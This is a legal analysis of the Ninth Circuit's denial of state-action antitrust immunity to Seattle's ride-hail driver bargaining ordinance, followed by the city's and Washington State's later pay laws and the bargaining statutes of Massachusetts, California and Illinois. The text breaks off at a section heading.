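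Whether an old law covers a transaction depends on whether the law addresses that kind of transaction, not on whether legislators foresaw the device used to arrange it. The novelty of Uber and Lyft was at most evidence of what the legislators had been thinking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce best explained why it was relevant. It wrote that the apps had "heightened the importance" of the relationship between drivers and dispatchers, which lawmakers in 1996 had less reason to think about.

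In 2015 the legislature made companies such as Uber and Lyft responsible for insuring rides. The companies raised this law at oral argument in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, but Judge Lasnik saw nothing in it to suggest that they were outside the older for-hire statute. He noted in a footnote to his order that the insurance law recognized that a driver might already have the required coverage under that statute. That provision supports his view of what kind of business the companies were in, but not the city's claim about pay. If anything, the law suggests that the legislature had considered these companies, dealt with insurance, and left drivers' contracts alone.

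### Taxi dispatchers alone

The ordinance also covered Eastside for Hire, which the Ninth Circuit described as the largest dispatcher of taxis and for-hire vehicles in the Pacific Northwest. Its passengers call, text or email for a ride, and Eastside passes the request to a driver through a data terminal. Legislators in 1984 would have recognized this business, apart from the texts and emails. If the ruling had depended on smartphones, the court should have treated Eastside's drivers differently from Uber's.

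The panel treated Eastside like Uber and Lyft, naming all three when it concluded that the statutes did not cover the fees companies charge drivers. It would almost certainly have reached the same result in a case about taxi dispatchers alone.

The panel's idea of a separate referral market fits Eastside better than it fits the apps. If a driver collects $20 for a trip and pays the dispatcher a flat $150 a week however many trips she makes, it would be odd to call that $150 a rate charged for a ride. (The $150 is invented, but Eastside did charge by the week.) Harbor Rides instead takes a share of each fare, so its fee rises and falls with what the passenger pays.

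Seattle would have had some advantages in a case about dispatchers only. Dispatching was an old part of the taxi trade, so a court could more easily suppose that legislators meant to include it when they wrote about taxicab service. The state code's broad definition of transporting people would also have applied more directly. But legislators' familiarity with dispatching also counts against the city. A court can infer very little from their silence about Uber in 1996. If they knew that drivers paid dispatchers for referrals and still left those payments off a list of six powers, the omission looks more deliberate, and it would probably have been enough to defeat the city's claim under a test that demands a clear policy.

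Seattle asked for a rehearing, complaining in its *Defendants-Appellees' Petition for Rehearing or Rehearing En Banc* (2018) that the panel had faulted the statutes for not addressing "the specific form of regulation" in the ordinance. The city had a point about some of the panel's phrases, but it did not answer the panel's main reason, that the statutes dealt with another market. The court denied the petition on September 14, 2018, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2018). The order denying it, in the Ninth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle*, records that no judge on the full court had asked for a vote on the matter. The panel's ruling on immunity therefore stood unchanged.

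### Rooftop solar in Arizona

Four years later, the Ninth Circuit considered another new competitor in an old regulated industry in *Ellis v. Salt River Project* (2022). The defendant was a public utility that supplied more than 95 percent of the electricity used by about a million customers around Phoenix. Some had installed rooftop solar panels and were buying less power. In 2015 the utility adopted a price plan under which new solar customers could pay up to 65 percent more than under earlier plans, and raised other customers' rates by about 3.9 percent. Applications for solar systems in its territory fell by 50 to 96 percent. Four solar customers sued, alleging that the utility was protecting its monopoly.

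The utility claimed state-action immunity because Arizona had given it the power to set "just and reasonable" rates, and it argued that setting rates is anticompetitive by nature. The argument had support in precedent, since the Supreme Court had found a clear policy against competition in Mississippi's trucking statute, which used the same phrase. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because Arizona's legislature had also declared that a competitive market was the most effective way to establish just and reasonable electricity rates. Arizona had ordered public utilities to open their territories to competing suppliers and had forbidden them to calculate rates to make up for sales lost to "self-generation", such as by customers with solar panels.

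The utility pointed out that the state's regulator had not yet certified any competitor. The judges replied that the legislature had said utilities "shall" open their territories, and had not let the regulator choose between competition and monopoly.

The judges in the Arizona case cited the Seattle decision once, for the general rule that a state must have "affirmatively contemplated the displacement of competition". Arizona had a policy favoring competition in electricity, so they reached their result without needing to divide electricity into separate markets or ask whether legislators had foreseen the spread of rooftop panels. The Seattle panel read Washington's statutes as setting no policy on drivers' fees in either direction. A city or utility loses its immunity in both situations, but the Arizona case was much easier to decide.

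The solar customers still could not collect antitrust damages, because a separate federal law protects local governments from paying them. They could keep seeking a court order against the price plan.

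## Who must supervise: the state or the city

The Ninth Circuit panel's finding that there was no clear state policy was enough to deny immunity, but the panel also held that Seattle failed the supervision test because no State of Washington official would review the contracts between drivers and companies. Even a state statute expressly authorizing driver bargaining would not have been enough to give the ordinance immunity.

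The federal government had not asked for this second holding. The U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC said in a footnote to their joint brief that they took no view on whether the ordinance provided adequate supervision.

### Why the exception for cities did not apply

In *Hallie*, the Supreme Court exempted cities from state supervision because cities have little to gain from private price fixing. Under Seattle's ordinance, however, a union and a company would have negotiated the driver's share of the fare, and both had money at stake. Footnote 10 of *Hallie* covers such cases by requiring "active state supervision" of any "state or municipal regulation by a private party".

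The Ninth Circuit found a close parallel in *Southern Motor Carriers*, a trucking case. In that case, state commissions had final authority over every rate, but the Supreme Court still applied the supervision test because private bureaus had drafted the proposed rates. Some of those rates took effect if the commission did nothing. Seattle's drivers and companies would also have chosen the price before an official saw it.

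In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Judge Lasnik had also thought that the private bargaining needed supervision, although the city's act of passing the ordinance did not. He and the panel disagreed about who could supervise the bargaining.

The State of Washington and the states that joined its brief for rehearing went further, arguing that no private party set prices under the ordinance because the decision belonged to the Director, who reported to elected officials. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, had used similar reasoning in a 2002 dispute over telephone service for prisoners in Detroit. It treated the city as the "effective decision maker" and did not require supervision.

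That argument resembles Seattle's claim that the ordinance was a unilateral restraint. It is hard to reconcile with the trucking case, where the commissions' power to block a rate did not exempt the truckers' bureaus from the supervision test. The precedent is limited because the federal government had conceded that the states supervised the bureaus, and nobody argued the point. Even so, the panel had fairly good support for requiring some kind of supervision.

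### Lasnik's case for city supervision

Lasnik accepted the Director as supervisor mainly because nothing suggested that Seattle could order a state official to do the job. If the supervisor had to be a state official, he wrote in a footnote, a legislature could clearly authorize its cities to displace competition and the cities would still be unable to act. He thought that such a rule would "eviscerate Parker".

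This was a little too strong. A city with clear authority could still cap fares or limit taxi numbers by its own decision, and a legislature that wanted private bargaining could also appoint a state supervisor. But Lasnik was right that the city could not fix the defect alone.

He also had a precedent from his own appeals court, the Ninth Circuit's *Tom Hudson & Associates, Inc. v. City of Chula Vista* (1984). In Judge Poole's account, two trash removal companies and their owners sued Chula Vista, California, and a competing private firm over the city's exclusive trash collection franchise. The firm with the franchise proposed its rates, and the city reviewed and approved them. The court accepted the city's review as adequate supervision, reasoning that the rates were "directly attributable to the action of the city".

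A Ninth Circuit panel must normally follow the court's earlier decisions, so the Seattle panel had to explain why it did not follow *Tom Hudson*. It wrote that *Tom Hudson* came before *Hallie* and had not decided whether a city could be the supervisor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued the same in its opening brief, saying that the parties in *Tom Hudson* disputed only how much supervision the city exercised and that the court assumed a city could be the supervisor.

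The second reason is good, because an assumption that nobody challenged is weak authority. The date of *Tom Hudson* matters less, because the requirement of supervision by the state "itself" goes back to *Midcal* in 1980, which the judges in *Tom Hudson* cited. If those words plainly excluded cities, they already did when *Tom Hudson* was decided in 1984.

### The panel's reading of footnote 10

The panel based its case for state supervision mostly on the wording of *Hallie*. Footnote 10 of that opinion refers to "state or municipal" regulation but then only to "state" supervision. The panel found it "highly improbable" that the justices would distinguish states from cities and then confuse the two in the same sentence. It also listed several other opinions in which the Supreme Court called for supervision by "the State" or "the State itself", and concluded that the Court "means what it states".

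Seattle replied that "state" was shorthand for the state and all its agents, including cities. It cited a 1987 article by Merrick Garland, later U.S. attorney general, who had read the word in the footnote as covering supervision by either a state or a city. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce answered in its reply brief that *Hallie* was entirely about the difference between states and cities, so the justices were unlikely to have used the word loosely. The Chamber had also pointed out that the same sentence refers to a "clearly articulated state policy". Everyone agrees that a city's policy cannot meet that requirement, and the Chamber saw no reason to read "state" more broadly a few words earlier.

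This is a persuasive reading of one sentence but a less convincing account of what the Supreme Court has decided. *Hallie* involved no private party with power to regulate, so the justices did not need to decide who should supervise one. The footnote is about which bodies need a supervisor, rather than which can serve as one, and it begins with whether a state agency would need supervision when it restricts competition itself.

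The other opinions on the panel's list have the same limitation. The Court contrasted the state with wine producers who set prices that no official reviewed in *Midcal*, with title insurers in *Ticor*, and with dentists in *Dental Examiners*. No city had offered to supervise anyone in those cases, and the word "state" meant government as opposed to private business.

### Sovereignty and local interests

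The panel also relied on the fact that cities, unlike states, are not sovereign. The panel thought that counting a city's review as the state's would eliminate this distinction, on which the doctrine depends.

Seattle pointed out that the Supreme Court accepts state agencies, such as the trucking commissions, as supervisors even though they are not sovereign either. The State of Washington and its allies argued that choosing whether to work through a state commission or through city governments is part of a state's sovereignty.

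A state agency still differs from Seattle's Director in that it answers, at least indirectly, to voters across the state, while the Director answered to Seattle. Someone from a suburb who takes a taxi to a Seattle hospital may pay for the city's policy but has no vote on it. This difference in accountability fits the requirement in *Dental Examiners* that a state accept political responsibility for restraints on competition, and it supports the panel's position better than the grammar of a footnote does.

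But *Hallie* already allows cities to impose such costs. With a clear state policy behind it, Seattle could order every company to keep no more than 20 percent of a fare, and no state official would have to check the figure. Under the panel's rule, the same city could not approve a 20 percent share that a union and a company had negotiated, which seems odd if the city can be trusted to set that share itself.

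The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that city supervision of private parties combines two dangers. The private parties may serve themselves, and the city may favor local interests over those of the state. The Chamber said these dangers reinforce each other because local officials are close to the groups they regulate. It alleged a "too-cozy relationship" between the Teamsters and some Seattle officials. Seattle called the evidence double hearsay.

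The Chamber strengthened this argument with *Omni*, the billboard case, in which the Supreme Court held that a city keeps its immunity even if its officials conspired with the company they favored. If courts will not look for corruption afterward, they have more reason to insist that the conditions for immunity be met before granting it. The Court drew the same conclusion in *Dental Examiners*, though not about cities as supervisors.

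How much weight this deserves depends on how specific the state's policy is. In *Hallie*, the Court relied on clear articulation to keep cities from pursuing local interests at the state's expense. A detailed statute can prevent that because a city official would have to measure each contract against the legislature's goals, while a vague one gives the official little to apply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce linked the two tests when it complained that Seattle wanted a loose reading of both, and that at some point a court had to make sure the state was "calling the shots". The panel could have ruled that city supervision is adequate only under a specific state policy. Seattle would still have lost, but other cities would have kept more freedom.

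### What the rule costs a state

States commonly leave trash collection, ambulances and taxis to their cities, which often rely on private firms to provide these services. The State of Washington and its allies told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling might force states to create new offices to supervise local programs. They quoted a 1983 Eighth Circuit decision about ambulances in Kansas City, in which the judges warned of "duplicative, wasteful regulation" and loss of local autonomy.

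The state-supervision requirement could reach arrangements like Chula Vista's. If a trash company proposes a monthly fee and the city council approves it, the company has helped set the price. The panel limited its holding to cases in which private actors "exercise substantial discretion in setting the terms" of city regulation, but it did not say how much discretion is substantial. A cautious city would have to either set the fee itself or find a state official willing to review it.

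A driver contract would need two reviews. Seattle's Director would decide whether the 20 percent share served the city's goals, and then a state official would have to study the same contract and reach an independent judgment. The state official would need staff, data on fares and earnings, and some knowledge of Seattle's streets. This would be an expensive way to satisfy a federal test for a program in one city. The expense would be easier to justify for a statewide program, in which one state office could review every contract under the same standard.

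The First Circuit, which had accepted city supervision in a 1993 waste disposal case from Maine, quoted a leading antitrust treatise that called it absurd to let a city regulate taxi rates "only if a state agency also supervises the private taxi operators". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that the treatise had missed the point, because a city that sets taxi rates is not letting the operators set them. That distinction is fair when the city fixes the fare, but it is harder to apply when the operators propose the fare and the city merely approves it, which is a common way to regulate prices.

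### Other courts

The states told the Ninth Circuit that every other federal appeals court to consider city supervision had taken a different approach from the panel's. They cited the Kansas City, Maine and Detroit cases and a 2003 decision by the Second Circuit in New York. This was a good reason to rehear the case, although some of the decisions support the states' argument better than others. The Kansas City case was decided before *Hallie*. The First Circuit decided the Maine case after *Hallie*, but it called the question difficult and relied partly on *Tom Hudson* and the Kansas City case.

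The Chamber found only one decision to support its position, a 1985 order in which the Sixth Circuit withdrew an earlier statement that cities could supervise private parties. The court wrote that the statement "may not be a completely accurate statement of the law" after *Hallie*, but it did not hold that the statement was wrong.

No other federal appeals court appears to have adopted the panel's rule since 2018. The Ninth Circuit has continued to exempt cities from supervision when they restrict competition directly, as in a dispute over an exclusive waste franchise in Nevada. The Seattle decision binds federal trial courts in nine western states, while a city in Maine or Missouri can still cite precedent that lets it supervise private firms on its own. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

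### Whether the Director's review was active enough

The panel held that only the state could supervise, so it did not decide whether the Director's review would otherwise have been adequate. The Supreme Court has developed the standard for adequate review mainly in three cases.

*Patrick v. Burget* (1988) arose in Astoria, Oregon, where most doctors on the staff of the only hospital belonged to one private clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, declined a partnership in the clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic later took part in proceedings to end his right to treat patients at the hospital. Oregon required hospitals to review their doctors' work in this way, but no state official both had and used the power to overturn a hospital's decision to exclude a doctor. The Court denied immunity, holding that some state involvement or monitoring is not enough.

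In *Ticor*, officials did have the power to reject title insurers' rates, which took effect unless the state objected within a set time. In Wisconsin and Montana, however, officials had at most checked some filings for mathematical accuracy, and had left others unchecked. The Court again denied immunity. It said the state need not regulate well, but must exercise enough "independent judgment and control" for the prices to result from "deliberate state intervention" and not simply from an agreement among private parties.

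The table sets the fixed requirements from *Dental Examiners* against the powers of Seattle's Director.

| Requirement | The Director under the ordinance |
|---|---|
| Reviews the substance of the decision | Had to find that a contract's terms promoted safe, reliable and economical service |
| Can veto or modify it | Could reject a contract or later withdraw approval, but could not rewrite it |
| Does not compete in the market | Was a city official with no ride business |
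| Actually uses the power | Never received a contract to review |

Lasnik thought the Director's role was easily sufficient. In the order for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, he stressed that the Director had to compare a contract with the legislature's goals and explain his decision in writing, rather than passively accept the contract. The parties could then challenge the decision in a state court. Lasnik called this role "at least as substantial" as the state's role in the raisin program in *Parker*. The comparison somewhat overstates the Director's role, because California's commission, unlike the Director, could change what the private parties had drafted.

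The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that this difference ruled out immunity. If the Director rejected a contract, the union and the company would negotiate again or go to a private arbitrator, so a private party would write every version. The Chamber also objected that no official took part in the bargaining. It called for a stricter standard than usual because price fixing is the most serious antitrust offense and private parties ran the entire process.

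The precedents give this objection limited support. In *Dental Examiners*, the Court required a power "to veto or modify", and a veto alone satisfies that wording. In *Patrick*, it asked whether officials could disapprove a private decision, not whether they had been present when doctors made it. Seattle added that a power to modify would matter little in practice, since the parties would follow the Director's written reasons to get their contract approved. A company that wanted delay might not follow them, but it could not put its own terms into effect by refusing.

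On the stricter standard, Seattle pointed to the trucking case, in which competitors proposed prices and some proposals took effect because officials did not act on them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that the trucking commissions could modify a proposal, and that Seattle's scheme involved two private groups with "warring private interests" instead of one group. The second point seems to favor Seattle, because truckers who propose a joint rate all want it to be high, while drivers face the opposition that Garden described. But opposed interests do not protect passengers if both sides can pass the cost on to them, so a supervisor would still have to examine how a contract would affect fares.

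If city supervision had counted, the ordinance's text would probably have met the supervision requirement. Whether the supervision was adequate in practice would have depended on the Director's work, which no court could assess before the first contract. Suppose Harbor Rides, the hypothetical company, had agreed with the union to keep 20 percent of each fare, and the Director had merely confirmed that 20 percent of $20 is $4 and signed the contract. His review would have closely resembled Wisconsin's review of title insurance. If he had instead obtained trip and earnings data, heard from passengers, and explained why a 20 percent share would keep experienced drivers on the road without raising fares too far, there would have been much more reason to treat the price as a government decision.

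### Telephone doctors in Texas

Supervision also decided an early stage of *Teladoc v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), another dispute over local regulation of a new technology company. Teladoc let patients consult a doctor by telephone, usually for less than an office visit. In April 2015 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, adopted a rule that generally required a face-to-face examination before a doctor could prescribe to a new patient. Twelve of the board's 19 seats were reserved for practicing physicians, many of whom competed with Teladoc for patients. Teladoc sued under the Sherman Act, and in May a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked the rule while the case continued.

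The board then claimed state-action immunity. Under *Dental Examiners*, decided that February, the board could not rely on being a state agency and had to show that someone outside it supervised its rules. It pointed to the Texas courts, which could strike down an invalid rule, and to the legislature, which reviewed the board periodically and could change the law.

Pitman rejected the claim in December 2015. A court could decide whether a rule exceeded the board's legal powers, but not whether it was good state policy. The legislature could overrule the board by passing a statute, but it can do that to any agency. No one was responsible for reviewing this rule and approving or vetoing it. Under *Patrick* and *Ticor*, a general power to intervene does not count as supervision.

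Texas therefore had the opposite problem from Seattle. Its courts and legislature were state bodies but did not review the substance of the rule, whereas Seattle's Director had to review every contract but worked for a city. Neither judge's reasoning on supervision depended on the technology, so a rule against house calls or a contract for ordinary taxi drivers would have raised the same questions.

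The medical board appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where the FTC and the Justice Department supported Teladoc. The board withdrew the appeal in October 2016, before the judges ruled. In May 2017 Texas enacted a law that let doctors treat new patients remotely without first meeting them in person. The board replaced its rule, and Teladoc dropped the suit later that year.

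## What Seattle and Washington did after the ruling

The case went back to Judge Lasnik in late September 2018, after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear it. Without its immunity defense, Seattle had to either show that driver bargaining was legal under antitrust law or change the ordinance.

### Removing pay from the bargaining

The Chamber and Uber planned to ask by December 7 for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. On December 3 the city told them it expected to amend the ordinance. The council passed the amendment on January 7, 2019, and it became law four days later.

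The amendment ended the companies' duty to bargain over "the nature and amount of payments" between them and their drivers, and barred the city from writing rules that would restore that duty. It also removed pay from the factors an arbitrator had to consider. Companies still had to bargain over the other subjects on the original list, including minimum hours.

SCC Insight's *Council considers revising ordinance allowing Uber/Lyft drivers to unionize* described the change as "cutting the heart out of the ordinance". The council's 2015 press release had listed pay first, and without pay to bargain over, drivers had less to trade for concessions on other subjects. Council President Bruce Harrell thought the city had other ways to regulate pay and expected to work on them early in 2019, according to SCC Insight's *Notes from today's Council meetings*.

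### The claims that remained

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Uber still objected to the amended ordinance. Their *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019), filed in February of that year, argued that the ordinance still authorized group boycotts, in which competitors act together to make a supplier or customer stop dealing with their rivals. The motion cited a 1941 Supreme Court case in which clothing makers refused to sell to shops that also bought from competing makers. Courts treat boycotts of this kind as per se violations.

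The Chamber based its argument on the union's exclusive role. A contract would cover every driver at a company, so the company would have to turn away anyone who did not accept the contract's terms. If the union at Harbor Rides, the hypothetical company with 3,000 drivers, negotiated a minimum of 15 hours a week, many of the 1,400 drivers who drove rarely or had just joined would lose access to the app. None of them would have counted in the vote on the union.

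This was a serious objection to a minimum-hours clause, but a weaker one to the ordinance as a whole. The *Rice* test requires conduct that is illegal in every case, and a contract that covered only background checks and brake inspections might exclude almost nobody. The Chamber replied, in effect, that exclusivity was the problem whatever the terms. It added that the council could not have wanted the ordinance without exclusivity, because companies would have hired drivers who rejected the contract. It asked Lasnik to block the whole law.

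The Chamber also wanted a ruling on the pay provisions that the council had just repealed. Courts usually decline to rule on a repealed law because the dispute is moot, meaning nothing is left to decide. But a defendant cannot always avoid a ruling by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled on a provision that a Texas city had already repealed from its arcade-licensing ordinance, because the city could have enacted it again. Seattle still maintained that bargaining over pay was legal, and the Chamber pointed out that a nine-member council could easily restore the pay provisions.

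Seattle asked for time to gather evidence first, to show that the labor exemption covered the drivers and that the per se rule did not fit their business. The Chamber said Seattle's labor argument could not be reconciled with the ordinance's design. It argued that Seattle had limited the ordinance to contractors to stay outside federal labor law, and now wanted the antitrust protection that labor law gives employees.

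Lasnik sided with the city on June 4, 2019. In his *Order Renoting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2019), he called the labor argument "not frivolous" and noted that the Clayton Act protects "the labor of a human being", a phrase that does not mention employees. He let the city investigate whether drivers were selling labor or a commodity, how much they invested in their vehicles and training, and how much they controlled the supply of rides.

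Seattle hoped to avoid the per se rule by proving that passengers were buying ready access to a car at a fixed price, and that no company could offer this unless drivers cooperated. Courts apply the rule of reason to some joint conduct, such as agreements among the teams in a sports league, because the product could not exist without it. Lasnik thought the facts might support the comparison, though he described the restraint on trade as "undeniable". But Uber already quoted passengers a single price without any bargaining among drivers, so the city would have had to explain why the product required drivers to negotiate their pay together.

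The court never ruled on these arguments. Lasnik scheduled the summary judgment motion for November 22, 2019, then moved it to February 7, 2020, at both sides' request in the *Order Granting Stipulated Motion to Renote Hearing Date*. He postponed it again a week before the February date. Meanwhile, the city had found another way to raise drivers' pay.

### Fare Share and the end of the lawsuit

In December 2018, New York City adopted the first minimum pay rule for ride-hail drivers in the United States. *The Tip of the Spear* (2026), an Oxford master's thesis based partly on interviews with people on both sides, describes the rule as the model that led Seattle's Teamsters to shift their efforts from bargaining to regulation. A union organizer interviewed for the thesis said that being "held up in court" had created "a level of fatigue" and that drivers needed money in their pockets.

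Mayor Jenny Durkan proposed a set of laws called Fare Share, which the council approved in November 2019. The city committed to a pay standard at least equal to its minimum wage for large employers, plus benefits and expenses. It would set the exact figure after a study. The plan also included money for housing and transit. One of the laws, the Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125976* (2019), protected drivers against deactivation, the loss of access to a company's app. A new Driver Resolution Center would represent deactivated drivers before an arbitrator for free.

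With Fare Share in place, the parties agreed to dismiss the lawsuit. On April 10, 2020, Lasnik, of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, signed the *Stipulation and Order for Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2020), which ended the two remaining antitrust claims but allowed the plaintiffs to bring them again. Neither side paid the other's legal fees.

Both sides presented the result as a success. In *City, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Rasier LLC Agree to Dismiss Collective Negotiations* (2020), the City of Seattle stressed the companies' commitment to help carry out Fare Share and not to challenge it in court or by ballot measure. The companies' statements, published with the city's, were more guarded. Uber said it expected cooperation to make challenges unnecessary, and Lyft said it saw no need for them "as long as that's the case".

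The U.S. Chamber of Commerce took credit for blocking the ordinance for more than four years and forcing the city to remove pay from the subjects of bargaining. It noted that the city had never put the ordinance into effect, and said the Chamber could revive the suit if Seattle tried again. *U.S. Chamber of Commerce achieves victory in antitrust challenge* (2020), from the Chamber's law firm, Jones Day, added that the city was not enforcing what remained of the ordinance.

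The Chamber's account is more accurate on bargaining, since no union had won certification under the ordinance and no company had negotiated a contract. On pay, the city could fairly claim to have achieved much of its original goal by other means, although drivers lost the right to negotiate the amount themselves.

The dismissal left the main antitrust questions open. No court decided whether drivers who bargained over pay under the ordinance would have been fixing prices illegally, whether to judge their bargaining under the per se rule or the rule of reason, or whether the labor exemption protected them. Courts also did not decide whether an exclusive contract would have been a boycott or whether Seattle had itself violated the Sherman Act.

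### Pay set by law

Later in 2020 the council unanimously passed the pay standard. One News Page's *'History making'* reported that companies had to pay drivers at least $0.56 a minute plus reasonable expenses, including time spent cleaning the car. Sixty minutes at that rate came to $33.60, about twice the city's minimum wage. New York's method sets a higher rate for time with a passenger to make up for unpaid waiting between trips. While Seattle's ordinance was still in committee, Capitol Hill Seattle's *Seattle ready to set minimum wage for Uber, Lyft drivers* reported that it would take effect on January 1, 2021, and ensure that drivers received their tips.

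An Uber executive interviewed for *The Tip of the Spear* said the city's fixed rates had "killed the business in lower-income zip codes". That claim is hard to assess because the pandemic had already cut Uber's Seattle bookings by 60 to 70 percent in the spring of 2020, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The executive would have preferred a guaranteed floor that left Uber free to set individual fares. Drivers complained that the city's rates did not apply to trips that began in the suburbs or at the airport, which lies outside the city limits.

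Washington's legislature extended the approach statewide in 2022 with House Bill 2076. The last column of the table shows the bill's opening rates applied to a 15-minute, five-mile ride.

| Where the ride takes place | Per minute | Per mile | Minimum per trip | Pay for the example ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | $0.59 | $1.38 | $5.17 | $15.75 |
| Elsewhere in Washington | $0.34 | $1.17 | $3.00 | $10.95 |

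If a passenger in Seattle pays Harbor Rides $20 for this trip, the company can no longer keep its usual quarter of the fare and pay the driver $15. It has to pay the driver at least $15.75, so it must either take a smaller share or charge more for the ride. The law thus regulates how the fare is divided, which the Ninth Circuit had found the older taxi statutes did not do.

Drivers also gained an hour of paid sick leave for every 40 hours with passengers, and workers' compensation for injuries on the way to a passenger or during a ride. They could appeal a deactivation. The Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of transportation network companies during large-scale events* (2025) reprints the statute's definition of deactivation as a loss of access lasting more than three consecutive days. A 15-cent charge on each trip funded a statewide center to represent drivers.

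In return, the companies got a law that treats drivers as independent contractors and bars cities from adopting new ride-hail regulations. Seattle drivers kept their higher rates, but the council lost the power to raise them. Changes now have to come from the Washington State Legislature, which amended its rules for these companies in *Transportation Network Companies* (2025). The international Teamsters union opposed the 2022 bill, which its own Seattle local had negotiated, because of the contractor provision.

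The city's and state's pay standards did not need state-action immunity, because a rate set by government is a unilateral restraint, like Berkeley's rent ceilings. Drivers do not have to act together to receive it, so there is no private agreement for a state to authorize or supervise.

The state's rates came out of private bargaining. The bill's sponsor, Representative Liz Berry, told a committee that the companies and the Teamsters had negotiated "every penny". That looks like the process Seattle had planned, with the legislature in place of the city's Director. It differs legally because lawmakers could change any figure, and the rates bound the companies only because the legislature enacted them. The Supreme Court has also held since 1961 that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking a legislature for a law.

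The legislature could instead have authorized driver bargaining and had state officials supervise it, which would have answered both of the Ninth Circuit's objections. A state representative interviewed for *The Tip of the Spear* recalled that after Seattle's defeat, nobody was confident such a law would be legal, and that there was "no model to draw upon". Other states began passing driver bargaining laws in 2024.

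### A free-speech challenge

Companies can still sue over direct regulation on other grounds. In 2023 Seattle passed an ordinance to protect app-based workers, such as food couriers, from unwarranted deactivation. It does not cover ride-hail drivers. A company must give workers its deactivation policy in writing, and the policy must be "reasonably related" to "safe and efficient operations". The ordinance prohibits deactivating workers for certain reasons, such as average customer ratings alone.

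Uber and the delivery company Instacart argued that these requirements violated the First Amendment by forcing them to speak, and were too vague to follow. They did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations, and they raised no antitrust claim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting them.

On March 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to block the ordinance. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*, Judge Clifton (2026) reasoned that the city was regulating conduct, the closing of workers' accounts, and that any effect on speech was incidental. He wrote that even if the ordinance did regulate speech, it was commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less, and the rules were permissible. He also found the standard clear enough for an ordinary reader.

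Judge Bennett agreed that the ordinance was not vague but dissented on the speech question. He thought that requiring a company to write and publish a policy compels it to speak, and that the trial judge should have reconsidered the request under a stricter test. At the time of the ruling, a stay that both sides had accepted was still in effect and was to last until the appeals were finally resolved.

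## How Massachusetts, California and Illinois wrote their bargaining laws

Massachusetts voters approved a statewide bargaining law for ride-hail drivers in November 2024 through a ballot measure, Question 3. The law is now chapter 150F of the state's General Laws. California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1340 (AB 1340) on October 3, 2025, and Illinois's governor signed House Bill 5090 (HB 5090) on August 7, 2026. All three laws cover only drivers who are not employees under federal labor law, so antitrust law is as much of an obstacle for these drivers as it was for Seattle's.

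The new laws address both of the Ninth Circuit's reasons for denying Seattle immunity. Each adopts bargaining over drivers' pay as state policy and requires a state agency to approve every agreement. None relies on a city for supervision, and Illinois forbids its cities from regulating drivers' labor relations.

The three states also chose sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement sets terms for a whole industry. Seattle's drivers would have negotiated with each company separately, and the price-fixing charge was about agreements among drivers. Under the state laws, Uber and Lyft may also negotiate as a group and agree on what both will pay. Competing companies that did this on their own would be fixing the price of drivers' services, so the companies need immunity as much as the drivers do.

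### What the statutes say

Chapter 150F is much more direct than Washington's taxi statutes. Its opening section, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Findings and policy*, declares a policy "to displace competition with regulation of the terms and conditions of work" for drivers. It then lists the activities the Legislature intends to exempt from antitrust law: forming drivers' organizations and company associations so that the two sides can bargain across the industry. HB 5090, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act*, repeats most of this language.

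In *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025), the California Legislature concedes that agreements between drivers and companies have an "anticompetitive effect" but finds that the benefit to the state's economy outweighs it. The bill's statement of policy does not use the phrase "displace competition."

| | Massachusetts | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacing competition | State policy is "to displace competition with regulation" of drivers' working terms | Economic benefit of agreements "outweighs the anticompetitive effect" | Nearly the same words as Massachusetts |
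| Immunity | Drivers and companies immune "to the fullest extent possible" | "State action antitrust exemption" covers negotiations and other activities under the law | Same words as Massachusetts; also names drivers' organizations and the approved agreement |
| State reviewer | Secretary of Labor | Public Employment Relations Board, after a review by its general counsel | Department of Labor |
| What the reviewer must find or consider | That the terms advance the law's public purposes; for an arbitrator's terms, also a list of economic factors | That the agreement covers the required subjects, has no prohibited terms, advances state policy, has no anticompetitive effects beyond those the law contemplates, and came from fair bargaining or arbitration | Required subjects, economic factors and state policy |
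| Power to reject | Yes; can suggest changes, and can modify approved terms if the market changes | Yes; cannot rewrite the terms | Yes; can suggest changes |
| Impasse | Mediation after 180 days, then a driver vote between arbitration and removing the union | Mediation after 210 days, then arbitration that cannot impose higher pay | Mediation after 210 days, then arbitration that can set pay |
| Labor exemption also invoked | Yes, for drivers | Not in its statement of policy | Yes, for drivers, their organizations and companies |

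Massachusetts, oddly, sets a more detailed standard of review for arbitrated terms than for negotiated ones. The Secretary must consider the real cost of living, the companies' ability to pay, the effect on their services and several other factors when an arbitrator has written the terms. If the two sides have reached their own agreement, the text appears to require only a finding that the terms advance the law's public purposes, mainly sustainable pay and conditions for drivers and the settlement of disputes.

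California gives the most specific instructions to its reviewer, the Public Employment Relations Board, which otherwise handles labor relations in government. The board's general counsel may demand more evidence from the union and the companies, and must explain any recommendation in writing, even one to approve. The board then has 21 days to issue a final order.

California and Illinois also leave each company in exclusive control of the "pricing" of its product, which no agreement may take away. The clause presumably stops Uber and Lyft from using the talks to agree on passenger fares. They can still agree on drivers' pay, which both laws list as a subject of bargaining. Massachusetts's Chapter 150F has no equivalent clause, so to stop an agreement on fares, the Secretary would have to decide that it went beyond drivers' working terms.

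### How a union wins recognition

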